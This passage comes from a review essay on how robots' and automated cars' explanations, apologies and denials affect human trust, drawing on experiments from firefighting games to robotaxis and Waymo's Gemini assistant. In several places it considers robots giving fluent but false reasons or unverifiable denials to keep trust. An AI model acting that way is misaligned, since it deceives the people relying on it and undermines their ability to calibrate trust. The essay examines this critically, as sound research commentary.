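Results from a longer questionnaire were less favourable to the explanation. Players filled in a 20-question trust scale before and after the game, and their scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 points with it. Webb and colleagues count this in favour of the explanation because only the larger fall was statistically significant (p = 0.047 against 0.090). But the falls differ by about half a point, which is little evidence that the explanation made a difference. Players first filled in the scale before training with the robot, so the change also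 reflects how the robot compared with their expectations. However, ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose with the explanation and fell without it.

Players with more negative personal attitudes towards robots reported less trust after the game (a correlation of −0.383). This could mean that sceptics' trust is harder to regain after a refusal. However, this was the only significant correlation of the eight tested, and at least one this strong would appear by chance about one time in seven.

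### Why the explanation worked sooner in one experiment

The explanation prevented any loss of trust in the river mission, but in the fire it helped only afterwards. Trust also fell further after the refusal, by 36% of the scale's range even when the robot gave a reason, compared with about 17% after the unexplained detour. This comparison is rough because the scales differ. A single question about trust "now", asked during a fire, may capture irritation that an 11-item questionnaire about the robot's character would miss. Webb and colleagues similarly suggest that an immediate emotional response to rejection may be separate from the judgement that follows.

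The two robots' decisions also affected their partners differently. The detour was meant to get the robot and its partner to a shared goal faster, and nobody had asked the robot for anything at that moment. In the game, the robot refused the player's request in order to help a stranger, which left the player to face the fire alone for half a minute.

Trust may also depend on timing, mostly on when the harm occurs. Both robots gave their reasons as they acted. In the river mission, the detour had not yet harmed participants when the researchers measured trust. Once it did, in the missions that failed, trust in the explaining robot fell by about a point despite its explanation. Both experiments fit the idea that an explanation prevents confusion but does not make up for a loss people have just suffered. The loss in the game was temporary, and the robot had time to prove useful again. The failed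 river missions ended with the bad news, so nobody knows whether trust would have recovered there.

The stakes are harder to compare. A fire sounds more urgent than a supply drop, but both were fictional and neither group could lose anything outside the game. To isolate the effect of being refused, an experiment could have the firefighting robot leave to help the same stranger either just before or just after the player calls it.

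### Robots that enforce rules

A security robot that stops someone at a gate isn't that person's partner and may have no shared goal to appeal to. In SKEMA's interview *Pr. Valentina Pitardi*, the marketing researcher reports that people tend to comply less with instructions from robots than from humans, largely because they feel less fairly treated.

Xin Ye and Lionel Robert, of the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI), studied fairness and trust in security robots in *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026). They distinguish interactional fairness (how the robot treats people as it applies a rule) from distributive fairness (whether it applies the rule evenly). Clear explanations and consistent enforcement increased trust, according to UMSI's *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026).

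A bystander can partly check a robot's consistency by watching whether it stops other people for the same thing. But a robot can be consistently wrong. If its camera misreads every badge of a certain colour, it will turn away everyone who wears one and give them all the same clear explanation. The extra trust is deserved only if the robot also recognises violations correctly.

### When steadier trust is deserved

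When a robot leaves the agreed route, its human partner has to judge whether the turn is good. Suppose a robot makes 100 unexpected turns. Sixty are for good reasons, 20 happen because the robot misread its surroundings (for instance, it mistook mud for dry ground), and 20 happen because its navigation failed. If the robot never explains itself, its partner should be 60% confident that any given turn is good.

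If the robot gives a reason whenever it has one, right or wrong, an explained turn is good in 60 of 80 cases, or 75%, and an unexplained turn always means a navigation fault. An explanation then justifies some extra trust because it rules out a navigation fault. But the partner still can't tell the 60 good turns from the 20 misreadings, because both come with equally plausible reasons. If the robot's software also produced a fluent reason when navigation had failed, the chance that an explained turn was good would fall back to 60%, and the partner could no longer recognize a navigation fault by the missing explanation.

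In half of the explained missions in Kox and colleagues' experiment, the robot announced that the river had dried up when it had not dried up enough to cross. The researchers did not design these missions to test the effect of a wrong explanation. Until the result appeared, participants trusted this robot about as much as the one whose announcement was correct (p = 0.506). They had little way to tell the two apart, because both robots used the same words and the river was out of sight. The explanation prevented doubt about the bad detour as well as the good one. The failure then lowered trust by about the same amount whether or not the robot had given a reason, so the wrong explanation caused no detectable extra loss of trust.

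This robot was mistaken but not necessarily careless, since a river that looks dry may well be the faster way. As far as is known, none of these experiments included a robot that took a detour it should have recognised as a bad idea and then gave a good-sounding reason for it. In the firefighting game, the refusal was always justified, but the players never saw the person the robot was helping and had to rely on its message. A robot that sent the same message while doing nothing would presumably have won back just as much trust.

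Another paper with the same main title, *When Robots Say No* (2025), presents a benchmark for robots that refuse unsafe orders. In one scenario, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. People rate their trust in a robot that lifts the crate anyway, one that refuses because it is worried about the danger, and one that refuses but offers to bring a dolly. The danger is plain, so people can see that refusing is right. Their ratings don't measure how they would judge a robot that refused a safe request and called it dangerous.

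People do not accept every reason, though. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, a human or robotic partner led participants through a virtual environment and was supposed to warn them of danger. After participants ran into a hazard, some partners explained that they had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. This explanation restored participants' belief in the partner's ability but not in its benevolence or integrity, whether the partner was human or robotic. Participants may well have been right to hold back some trust, because the partner had knowingly put them at risk. They learned this only because the partner was candid, and only after the hazard.

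The experiments with justified surprises therefore support explanations as a remedy for under-trust. They do not show that people become better at telling a good detour from a bad one. To test that, researchers would have to include both kinds, with and without reasons, and let participants stop the robot. If reasons led people to stop fewer good detours but just as many bad ones, trust would be better calibrated as well as steadier. Participants on the river mission had to stay with the robot, so the experiment recorded what they thought of the detour but not whether they would have accepted it.

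Kox and colleagues recommend that a robot either ask permission before leaving the plan or agree with its partner beforehand on when it may do so. Asking takes time, and it protects the partner only if the request includes information the partner can use to judge it. A robot that says only "The river has dried up" encourages its partner to agree. A picture of the riverbed, with a warning that the robot has not tested whether the ground will bear their weight, would give the partner a reason to refuse.

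## Robots that fail at a task and say why

The firefighting robot did nothing wrong when it refused a call, so its explanation only had to keep people from trusting it less than it deserved. When a robot gives up on an errand or puts a part in the wrong place, people have reason to trust it somewhat less.

After a robot fails at a task, its explanation can help someone fix the problem, correct their expectations of the robot, or restore goodwill. Suppose a household robot fails to pick up the milk from the dining table. If it says "The carton is behind the cereal box," its owner knows to move the box. If it says "I can't find things that are hidden behind others," the owner knows when to expect the same trouble again. "Sorry, I'll do better" does neither, but it may leave the owner less annoyed. Success at one of these aims is poor evidence of success at another, since an owner who has forgiven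 the robot may still not know to move the box.

### Helping someone fix the problem

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested which details in a robot's explanation help non-experts most. Their simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons. For example, the object could be missing, hidden, out of reach or too close to other objects, or the controller that drives the robot could have an error.

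The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who had identified every fault before seeing any explanation. The other 70 first diagnosed six failures without help. They then diagnosed 12 more, either with one of four kinds of message or still without help, and suggested a remedy each time. The examples below are slightly reworded.

| What the message included | Example for a hidden object |
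|---|---|
| The failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| The failed action and its context | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |
| The failed action and the previous one | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object. |
| All three | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |

Messages with context helped most. People who received them improved at identifying faults by about 1.2 standard deviations more than people who got no explanation, and by about 0.8 more than people whose messages lacked context. They also improved at choosing remedies by about one standard deviation more than people who got no explanation, but not significantly more than people whose messages lacked context. These effect sizes are estimates from the published test statistics.

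A message with context states the cause, so people could identify the fault partly by reading the message. Choosing the remedy is a better test of understanding, because people have to work out what to do about a problem such as a hidden object. The fullest message significantly improved the choice of remedy only for internal faults, which people can't see by looking at the scene. They may not need a robot's help to decide what to do about a carton that is visibly out of reach.

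Das and colleagues recommend including both the context and the robot's previous action in explanations. The evidence for including the previous action is weaker. People whose messages mentioned it did better than people who received no explanation, but half of them also received the context. They report no significant advantage over messages that left the previous action out.

Because a robot in a home cannot rely on a researcher to write its messages, Das and colleagues trained a neural network to produce them from the robot's internal state, such as its distance from the object and which action had failed. They trained it on kitchen scenes and tested it in an office, where ten versions of the network gave the right explanation 82% of the time on average. In a second experiment with 41 people, messages from the best version helped people identify faults about as much as handwritten ones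 did. The improvement in choosing remedies, compared with no explanation, was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060).

The network sometimes described a controller error as an object being too far away, which could lead a trusting owner to move the milk instead of fixing the controller. An owner given no explanation might at least keep looking for the cause. The experiment did not test how people cope with a wrong diagnosis, or whether they could carry out the remedies they chose.

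### Knowing what to expect next time

Someone who knows why a robot failed can also judge whether it will fail again. In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) adapted Das and colleagues' messages for robots that inspect industrial sites far from their operators. Participants watched videos of a simulated robot completing two missions and failing five in a gas station. After each video, they chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence. They then read the robot's message and answered both questions again. At the end, they completed a trust questionnaire. The analysis covers 238 people.

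One group read only the robot's goal, "to move from Point A to Point B." The table shows how the messages changed people's answers.

| The robot's message | Correct diagnosis | Confidence | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | Little change | Little change | Lowest |
| Failed action | Slightly worse, not significant | Little change | Significantly below the fullest message |
| Failed action and history | Slightly worse, not significant | Higher | No significant difference from other groups |
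| Failed action and reason | Better | Higher | No significant difference from other groups |
| Failed action, reason and history | Better | Higher | Highest |

The message with history but no reason described the robot setting off, slowing down and stopping, which participants had just watched. It made them more confident in their diagnosis but no more accurate, much like the placebic reason at the copying machine. An overconfident operator might send a technician with the wrong tools without checking first.

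Robb and colleagues conclude that explanations can help rebuild trust after an error. But they measured trust only once, after all the missions, so they could compare groups but could not observe trust recovering. It is also unclear whether the extra trust was deserved, because everyone had watched the same kinds of failure and nobody had to decide whether to send the robot out again.

The experiment did not ask people to predict how the next mission would go either, though a correct diagnosis makes that possible. If the robot stopped because its battery was low, an operator can trust it again once it has recharged, at least on short routes, but recharging won't help if the path was blocked. A message could state the consequence directly, for example that the robot needs a full battery for any route longer than 500 metres, so that the operator doesn't have to work it out.

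People can also learn what to expect just by seeing a robot fail. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot. The robot failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. Each time, it either froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a piece in the wrong place, or moved its arm as if it were holding a piece it had failed to grip. Some participants saw the same failure three times, and others saw all three kinds.

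After the second failure, people who had seen two different kinds rated the robot less intelligent than people who had seen the same kind twice. By the third failure this difference had disappeared, and trust did not differ significantly at any point. The results only slightly support the researchers' earlier suggestion that people adapt more easily to a failure they have seen before. This may be because two or three failures are too few to establish a pattern.

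### Apologies, denials and promises

Trust repair means anything a robot says or does to restore trust after an error. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) distinguishes four verbal strategies. An apology expresses regret, a denial rejects the blame or shifts it to someone else, an explanation gives the reason for the error, and a promise commits the robot to doing better.

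A robot's apology may need little detail to raise its trust score. After some failures, the tangram robot carried on as if nothing had happened. After others, it said, "Something might have gone wrong with me," apologised and asked the person to make any necessary fixes. In a third condition, it named its error, apologised and, if it had misplaced or failed to grip a piece, corrected the mistake. For those two errors, people trusted the robot more when it acknowledged the failure than when it ignored it. The exact explanation with a correction did not raise trust significantly more than the vague apology, although only the correction saved the person any work. When the robot had frozen and then resumed by itself, neither message made a significant difference to trust.

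*An error occurred!* (2021) describes a virtual reality experiment that compared giving users no explanation of a robot's error, an explanation, and an explanation with a solution. The researchers added the solution because users in a pilot study cared more about how to solve an error than why it had happened. Among the 30 participants, the robot's mistake lowered trust, and neither type of explanation raised it again. Yet participants said the explanations helped them to trust or distrust the robot. If they were right, some may have become more trusting and others less, leaving the average unchanged. The experiment was also small enough that it could have missed a modest overall rise in trust.

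Esterwood and his colleague Lionel Robert tested what happens when a robot keeps making mistakes. In their simulated warehouse, a robot picked up boxes and a person checked each serial number against a display before the robot put the box on a conveyor belt. Every wrong box slowed the team down. The University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023) reports that 240 people took part and that none of the four strategies for repairing trust fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes. According to Esterwood, this was true of both its perceived ability and its perceived integrity. Denials worked worst, and the other three strategies worked about equally well.

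Robert compared the result to the saying "three strikes and you're out", and it could also mean that people took the robot's mistakes into account. A robot that has offered three wrong boxes in a ten-box task is less able than it first seemed, so an apology that restored its original ability rating would have made the rating inaccurate. An honest account of an honest mistake, however, gives no reason to think less of the robot's integrity.

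Promising to improve carries a particular risk because another failure breaks the promise. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a promise increased trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that made a promise and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. A designer who knows the fault is still there should expect the second result.

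Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants, comparing each trust-repair strategy with no attempt at repair. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood calls the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful." This is disappointing for anyone who wants robots to regain people's trust, but also somewhat reassuring, because most of these messages offer little evidence that the robot will do better.

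### Sad faces and charming robots

If verbal explanations achieve little, facial expressions might work better. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot with an arm and a small screen. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in another. In each task, it succeeded once and then failed. After the failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

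Trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 out of 100 when the robot failed to deliver and rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and rose to 61.8, recovering 38%. Every participant received the apology, so the experiment cannot show how much trust would have returned without it.

The apology improved ratings of the robot's friendliness and communication the most, and ratings of its competence less. This seems reasonable, since a sad face is evidence that the robot is polite but not that it can count bricks.

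Naderi and colleagues also compared the five participants with the most negative attitudes towards robots and the five with the most positive. After the failed delivery, the apology lowered the sceptics' trust further. Several said that on a noisy building site, with little time, they would rather have immediate action and a clear explanation than a scripted apology. The enthusiasts did not respond much to the apology. Groups of five are too small to establish a difference between sceptics and enthusiasts, but the sceptics' reasons apply to anyone with building work to finish.

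After the first task, 90% of participants were willing to give the robot another chance at a similar task, but after the second only 63% were. The robot had succeeded in half of its attempts both times, but people had twice as much evidence after the second task. Those who refused despite the robot's second apology often pointed out that it had made two errors in two simple tasks.

An expressive manner may even make a robot's errors more damaging. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied conversations with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. The 50 participants were all men. Half met a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured and nodded, and half met one that spoke the same lines without moving. The men chose items for survival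 on a desert island and ranked paintings, and the robot tried to change their minds. Its arguments made sense in the first two rounds. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical reasons.

Once these errors began, the robot's influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half. Trust in both versions dropped sharply, but the drop was closely linked to the men's decisions only when the robot was expressive. Errors by the expressive robot also increased activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. Levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, rose too, and men with higher levels trusted the expressive robot less. Ayaz and colleagues therefore linked the hormone to suspicion rather than affection.

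The chain from brain activity to hormones, trust and decisions comes from exploratory analyses. The errors always came in the last round, when people may also have been tired, although additional analyses with a varied order showed small effects in the same direction. The robot's errors also broke conversational manners, and people might take it less personally when an expressive robot drops a box.

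The fall in influence seems healthy, because a robot that gives illogical reasons should persuade fewer people. It is harder to judge whether the expressive robot aroused too much suspicion, since a ranking of paintings has no correct answer. Given this finding, a designer who adds a sad face to a robot to repair trust risks making people take the original error more personally.

### When trust should stay lost

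Restoring trust in a robot is undesirable if it is still too unreliable for the job. The guide robots at Merced admitted their wrong turns, and most people still followed them towards danger. In less dangerous tasks, researchers can calculate how much reliance is too much.

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, had people deliver medicine in a simulated hospital. For each delivery, the person either sent a robot alone or steered it by remote control. Sending it alone earned 50 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, while steering it always earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time on its own. If *p* is its success rate and *r* is the share of deliveries on which the person sends it alone, the expected score per delivery is

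30 + r × (150p − 130)

The term in brackets is positive only if *p* is above about 87%. At 75%, always steering the robot earns an average of 30 points per delivery, while always sending it alone earns 12.5. The scores don't account for the effort of steering, but the researchers had told participants to maximise their points. A message that persuaded people to send the robot alone more often would therefore have lowered their scores.

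What the robot said after a failure apparently affected whether people kept trusting it. Mangalindan and colleagues used a statistical model to infer from each person's choices whether their trust was high or low. When trust was high, people sent the robot alone on 91% to 100% of deliveries, and when it was low, on about half. After a failure, high trust stayed high 88% of the time if the robot denied responsibility, 83% if it gave a short explanation, 74% if it gave a long one and 67% if it apologised and promised to improve. When trust was already low, a long explanation restored it 10% of the time and an apology with a promise 4%. Denials and short explanations never did. These estimates come from only 16 people, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

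Denial was the best way to preserve trust in the hospital but the worst in the warehouse. People in the warehouse could see that the serial number was wrong. People in the hospital scenario learned of the failure from a report and could not check the robot's claim that nobody had been there to receive the medicine. If that explains the difference, denials preserve trust best when people can't easily check them. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials unless they are true.

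The long explanations also made claims that nobody could check. One was that the error would not happen again because a staff member had cleaned a smudged camera, but each delivery used a robot with a new name, and the robots' overall success rate stayed at 75%.

A better test of trust repair is whether people's later reliance follows the robot's later success rate. An experimenter could let each robot fail, then secretly fix half of them. Only some people would get a message after the failure. The experimenter would then count how often people sent each robot out alone. The invented results below use the hospital's scoring and assume a success rate of 95% for the fixed robots and 75% for the others.

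| After the failure | Mended robot sent alone | Unmended robot sent alone | Average points per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 55% | 45% | 29.5 |
| Apology | 75% | 65% | 29.0 |
| Accurate report on whether the fault remains | 85% | 20% | 33.6 |

The apology increases reliance on both the repaired and the unrepaired robot by 20 percentage points. The average score still falls slightly, because the extra deliveries by unrepaired robots lose more than those by repaired robots gain. The apology would probably look successful on a trust questionnaire. The accurate report increases reliance on the repaired robot and reduces reliance on the unrepaired one.

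The first few deliveries after the message matter most, because people who use a robot long enough may learn its success rate without any explanation. The experimenter should also vary the task. If the robot fails only when its camera faces bright light, people who understand the fault should stop sending it past sunny windows but keep using it elsewhere.

The trust repair experiments described here could not apply this test because their robots' performance did not depend on whether anyone had fixed the fault. The tangram robot failed on schedule regardless of what it had said, and the hospital robots' success rate never changed. According to the University of Michigan, Esterwood advises that robots should master a task before trying to regain people's trust. Under the hospital experiment's scoring, mastery would mean a success rate above 87%, because below that rate each extra delivery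 the robot gets by apologizing loses points on average.

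## Automated cars that announce what they do and why

When an automated car brakes on a street that looks empty, the people inside can't tell at first whether it has made a mistake or detected something they missed. An announcement could explain the braking, but what it should contain depends on who it is for. A driver who shares control has a second or two to decide whether to steer, brake or do nothing. A passenger in a driverless taxi isn't allowed to touch the wheel or pedals, and mostly needs to know whether the ride is still going normally. A pedestrian at the kerb needs to know whether the car has detected them and will stop, and can't hear a voice inside the cabin.

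Most of the experiments below concern people inside the car. Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, names talking characters on the outside of vehicles as a subject for later research, because they could also pose risks to other road users. Unlike a voice in the cabin, a sign on the bonnet that reads "stopping" could mislead pedestrians, because two people on opposite kerbs may each think it is meant for them when the car has noticed only one.

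### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) studied drivers who shared control with the car. In a simulator made from half a Ford Mustang, 64 students drove a 12 km course through city, suburbs and highway. They steered, but the car braked by itself when debris or a jaywalker appeared. One group of 16 got no message about the braking. The others heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead").

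Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Among drivers who were not told what the car was doing, hearing the reason made no difference to their driving.

Drivers who heard both parts drove most safely but reported the most anxiety, annoyance and frustration. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") felt best, so a manufacturer that asked customers which message they liked would probably choose that one. Koo and colleagues recommend giving both parts when safety is at stake and the reason alone at other times.

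Koo and colleagues suspect that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car had taken charge, so that they paid less attention even to steering, which was still their job. That would be a form of over-trust. Alternatively, wondering why the car was braking may have distracted drivers, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Koo and colleagues attribute the unpleasantness of the longer message to information overload, but they did not measure workload.

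The safety result should be replicated before it guides car design. Leaving the road edge was the only one of six driving measures to show a significant effect. The published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, which a strict correction for six measures would raise to about 0.065.

### Seven seconds' notice

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested when a car should explain its actions. Its 32 participants sat in a simulator built around a Nissan sedan that did all the driving. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, and on each drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing lanes or taking another route.

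On one drive, the car explained nothing. On another, it gave its reason seven seconds before acting ("Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."). On another, it gave its reason within a second after acting ("Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."). On the remaining drive, it asked for permission ("Unclear lane lines, reroute?") and did nothing if the person refused.

People gave the highest trust ratings to the car that explained itself in advance. They also preferred it to the silent car and to the one that asked permission. But trust averaged over the early and late explanations did not differ significantly from trust in the silent car (p = 0.482), so explaining was not enough in itself to raise trust. Du and colleagues think timing may account for disagreements between earlier experiments, since cars that explained themselves in advance had generally made a better impression. In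 an experiment by Körber and colleagues, a car that explained itself only after asking the driver to take over did not gain significantly more trust, although drivers felt they understood it better.

Neither workload nor anxiety differed significantly between the four drives. Both were low throughout, at 3.5 out of 20 for workload and 2.6 out of 7 for anxiety, so there was little of either for an explanation to reduce.

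Kox and colleagues recommended that a robot ask permission before it leaves an agreed route. In Du and colleagues' simulator, the car seemed less intelligent when it asked permission than when it explained in advance, perhaps because it seemed unable to decide for itself. But the effect of asking on trust depended on how participants reported their trust. When they ranked the four drives at the end, the car that asked permission ranked about as high as the one that explained in advance, and higher than the other two. Across all drives, trust ratings and rankings correlated at only 0.20.

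Each version of the car faced different events, which may account for some of the difference in trust. The car that explained itself afterwards had to avoid a truck that stopped abruptly, while the one that explained itself in advance slowed down for an oversized vehicle.

A car also cannot always give advance notice. In seven seconds it covers almost 100 metres at 50 km/h, and more than 200 at 110 km/h. It can announce a change of route or a slow lorry from that far away, but not a child who runs out from between parked cars. In the events most likely to startle people, the car may only be able to explain its actions afterwards.

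### Right driving, wrong explanation

A car can also do the right thing and give the wrong reason. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos online of a simulated car dealing with hazards such as pedestrians, erratic drivers and flat tyres. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions. The car drove correctly in all three, and only its announcement changed. The researchers dropped three scenes because they found fault with the driving, which left 24 for analysis.

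The example announcements in the table are for a scene in which the car brakes for a pedestrian. All differences between the three versions were significant.

| | Correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | Wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | Wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
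| Would rely on the car, not take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

People judged how well the car drove partly by how well it described what it was doing. Wrong explanations made them less satisfied with the explanations, as expected, but also less confident in the driving, although the driving had not changed. Their confidence fell by about 1.5 points when only the stated reason was wrong and 2.3 when the car also misstated its action.

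Whether that is a mistake depends on where the announcement comes from. Suppose that 90% of cars perceive the road well and mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist in 2% of scenes, while the other 10% make this mistake in 20% of scenes. If the announcement reports what the driving system has perceived, one such mistake lowers the chance that the car perceives well from 90% to 47%, and the passenger is right to worry. If a separate program writes the announcements and makes this mistake equally often in every car, the chance stays at 90%. A passenger who hears "cyclist" can't tell whether the word reflects what the driving system perceived or came from a separate program.

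People's confidence in the car's driving fell by about another half point when the car wrongly announced an action that would have caused a crash. If a car says it is merging into traffic while it slows down in its own lane, a passenger may fear that it is about to merge.

People were less likely to rely on the car in dangerous scenes and more likely to in difficult ones. The share who chose to rely on it fell by about 7 percentage points for each extra point of perceived harm on the ten-point scale. It rose by about 6 percentage points for each extra point of difficulty, perhaps because people doubted that they could drive better themselves. Dangerous scenes also tended to be difficult (a correlation of 0.69), so the two effects are hard to separate with only 24 scenes. Compared with a correct explanation, a wrong reason reduced comfort more in difficult scenes and less in dangerous ones.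 When the explanation also gave the wrong action, comfort fell by about the same amount whatever the scene.

The study's design probably made people pay more attention to the announcements than they would on an ordinary ride. They saw the same scene three times with only the words changed, and afterwards they rated accurate explanations as more important to their choices than the car's driving ability. After 27 videos, 18 of them with wrong explanations, people's general trust in automated cars had not changed significantly, although they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

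Kaufman and colleagues conclude that people may reject a car that drives perfectly if it explains itself badly. If good explanations make people think better of the driving, people could also trust a car that drives badly because it describes its actions fluently, which would be more dangerous. The experiment did not test this, because the car never drove badly.

### When the car should keep quiet

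Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study were watching the road, so they could catch a wrong announcement, but real passengers may be looking at their phones. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) put 41 people in the passenger seat of a driverless car in virtual reality. On some rides the car announced every event immediately. On others it followed fixed rules, written by the researchers, on whether to speak immediately, wait 20 seconds or say nothing. Both kinds of ride used the same recorded messages. After each event, passengers rated the interruption and the usefulness of the communication from 1 to 7.

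| Event | Passenger's activity | What the selective car did | Interruption (always speaks / selective) | Usefulness (always speaks / selective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Said nothing | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Said nothing | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with pauses | Spoke at once | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
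| Later arrival | Phone task with pauses | Waited | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Waited | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Said nothing | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

Overall, the selective car cut the interruption rating from 3.71 to 2.14. Delaying the message worked well for news that could wait, such as a blocked drop-off point, because it made the message less intrusive without making it significantly less useful. Staying silent also reduced interruption, but it was clearly less useful, even when passengers could see the event for themselves. Small differences in the table mean little, since the interruption ratings for the emergency vehicle differed by more than half a point even though both cars gave the same message at the same moment.

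On average, passengers trusted the two cars' decisions about when to speak almost equally (4.95 and 4.96). But the more a passenger had trusted automated vehicles before the experiment, the more their trust favoured the selective car (a correlation of 0.72). Sceptics tended to put more trust in the car that announced everything.

Their comments suggest that some passengers want messages as evidence that the car has detected what they have seen. One wanted to hear about the emergency vehicle because the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too." If the car says nothing about a pedestrian, it may have omitted the message because the pedestrian was obvious, or it may have failed to detect the pedestrian. Passengers who already trust the car assume that it detected the pedestrian. Marking the pedestrian silently on a screen could reassure those who don't trust the car without disturbing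 those who do.

### What driverless taxis show their riders

Commercial driverless taxis have such screens. Waymo (2019), which runs a large robotaxi service in the United States, described one that always shows a simplified view of what the car's sensors detect. If the car stops for longer than usual, the screen can add a message giving both the car's action and the reason for it, such as "yielding to pedestrians", and show where the pedestrians are.

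According to Google Design, an earlier version drew nearby traffic as laser points. A laser reflects only off the sides that face the car, so other vehicles looked half finished, and the designers worried that riders would doubt how well the car understood its surroundings. They replaced the points with solid blue rectangles. The half-drawn vehicles weren't errors, so the change may well have prevented undeserved doubt. But riders can't tell from the rectangles when doubt is justified unless the rectangles look different when the car's detections are uncertain.

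For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in China and took 22 rides themselves. Riders liked seeing the exact route, partly because they could check that the car was not taking a detour to raise the fare. Explanations of the car's own condition were poorer. One rider saw "sensor lost" on the dashboard, did not know what it meant, and said a more nervous person might have found it quite scary. The message was presumably accurate, but passengers could not tell from it whether the car could still drive safely, which is what they needed to know.

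Blind passengers can't use a screen of rectangles. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, a 2025 study of blind and low-vision passengers, participants said that trusting other people was part of their daily lives, and one suggested that sighted people would find it hard to ride blindfolded in a driverless car. According to the study, timely explanations are critical to keeping these passengers' confidence. They are also less likely to notice a wrong explanation, because they can't look at the street to check it.

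### Assistants that talk but do not drive

Waymo's spoken assistant, which might seem the obvious solution, has no access to real-time driving data, although it can ask the car to pull over (Android Authority, *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*, 2026). Waymo added the assistant, Google's language-model-based Gemini, to its new Ojai vehicles in August 2026. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) stresses that Gemini works independently of the Waymo Driver, the system that drives the car, and stays inactive until a rider turns to it. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) lists journey information, facts about Waymo and control of the cabin among the things the assistant offers.

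The assistant therefore can't know why the car has just braked. Before the release, Wong found instructions for the assistant in the code of Waymo's app. Under these instructions, the assistant was not to explain, confirm or comment on driving actions as they happened (Dataconomy, 2025). If a rider asked how it saw the road, it was to say that "the Waymo Driver" used sensors, rather than "I" use sensors. The instructions in the released version may differ.

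These rules address Hardin's concern. An assistant outside the driving system can only guess at the car's reasons from its behavior, as another passenger might, but it speaks with the car's authority. Riders may believe its explanations, depend on them and feel betrayed when they learn that these were guesses. An assistant that offers no guesses avoids this problem, but a rider who asks why the car has stopped must get the answer from the screen or Waymo's support staff.

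Engineers could instead give the assistant some of the driving system's data, which could make its explanations more accurate. Hardin warns against letting the assistant send information to the driving system without safeguards, because a passenger's complaint about slow driving might then make the car drive more aggressively. Making it clear to riders that the two systems are separate may not be simple either. Hardin cites an experiment that found no significant difference in trust between using one voice for both driving and entertainment and using a separate voice for each.

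*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) combines language models with a simulated car that can switch between fast and comfortable driving. The language models interpret the passenger's requests, determine when an explanation is needed and write a short one. Experiments on how passengers respond to such explanations still appear to be scarce.

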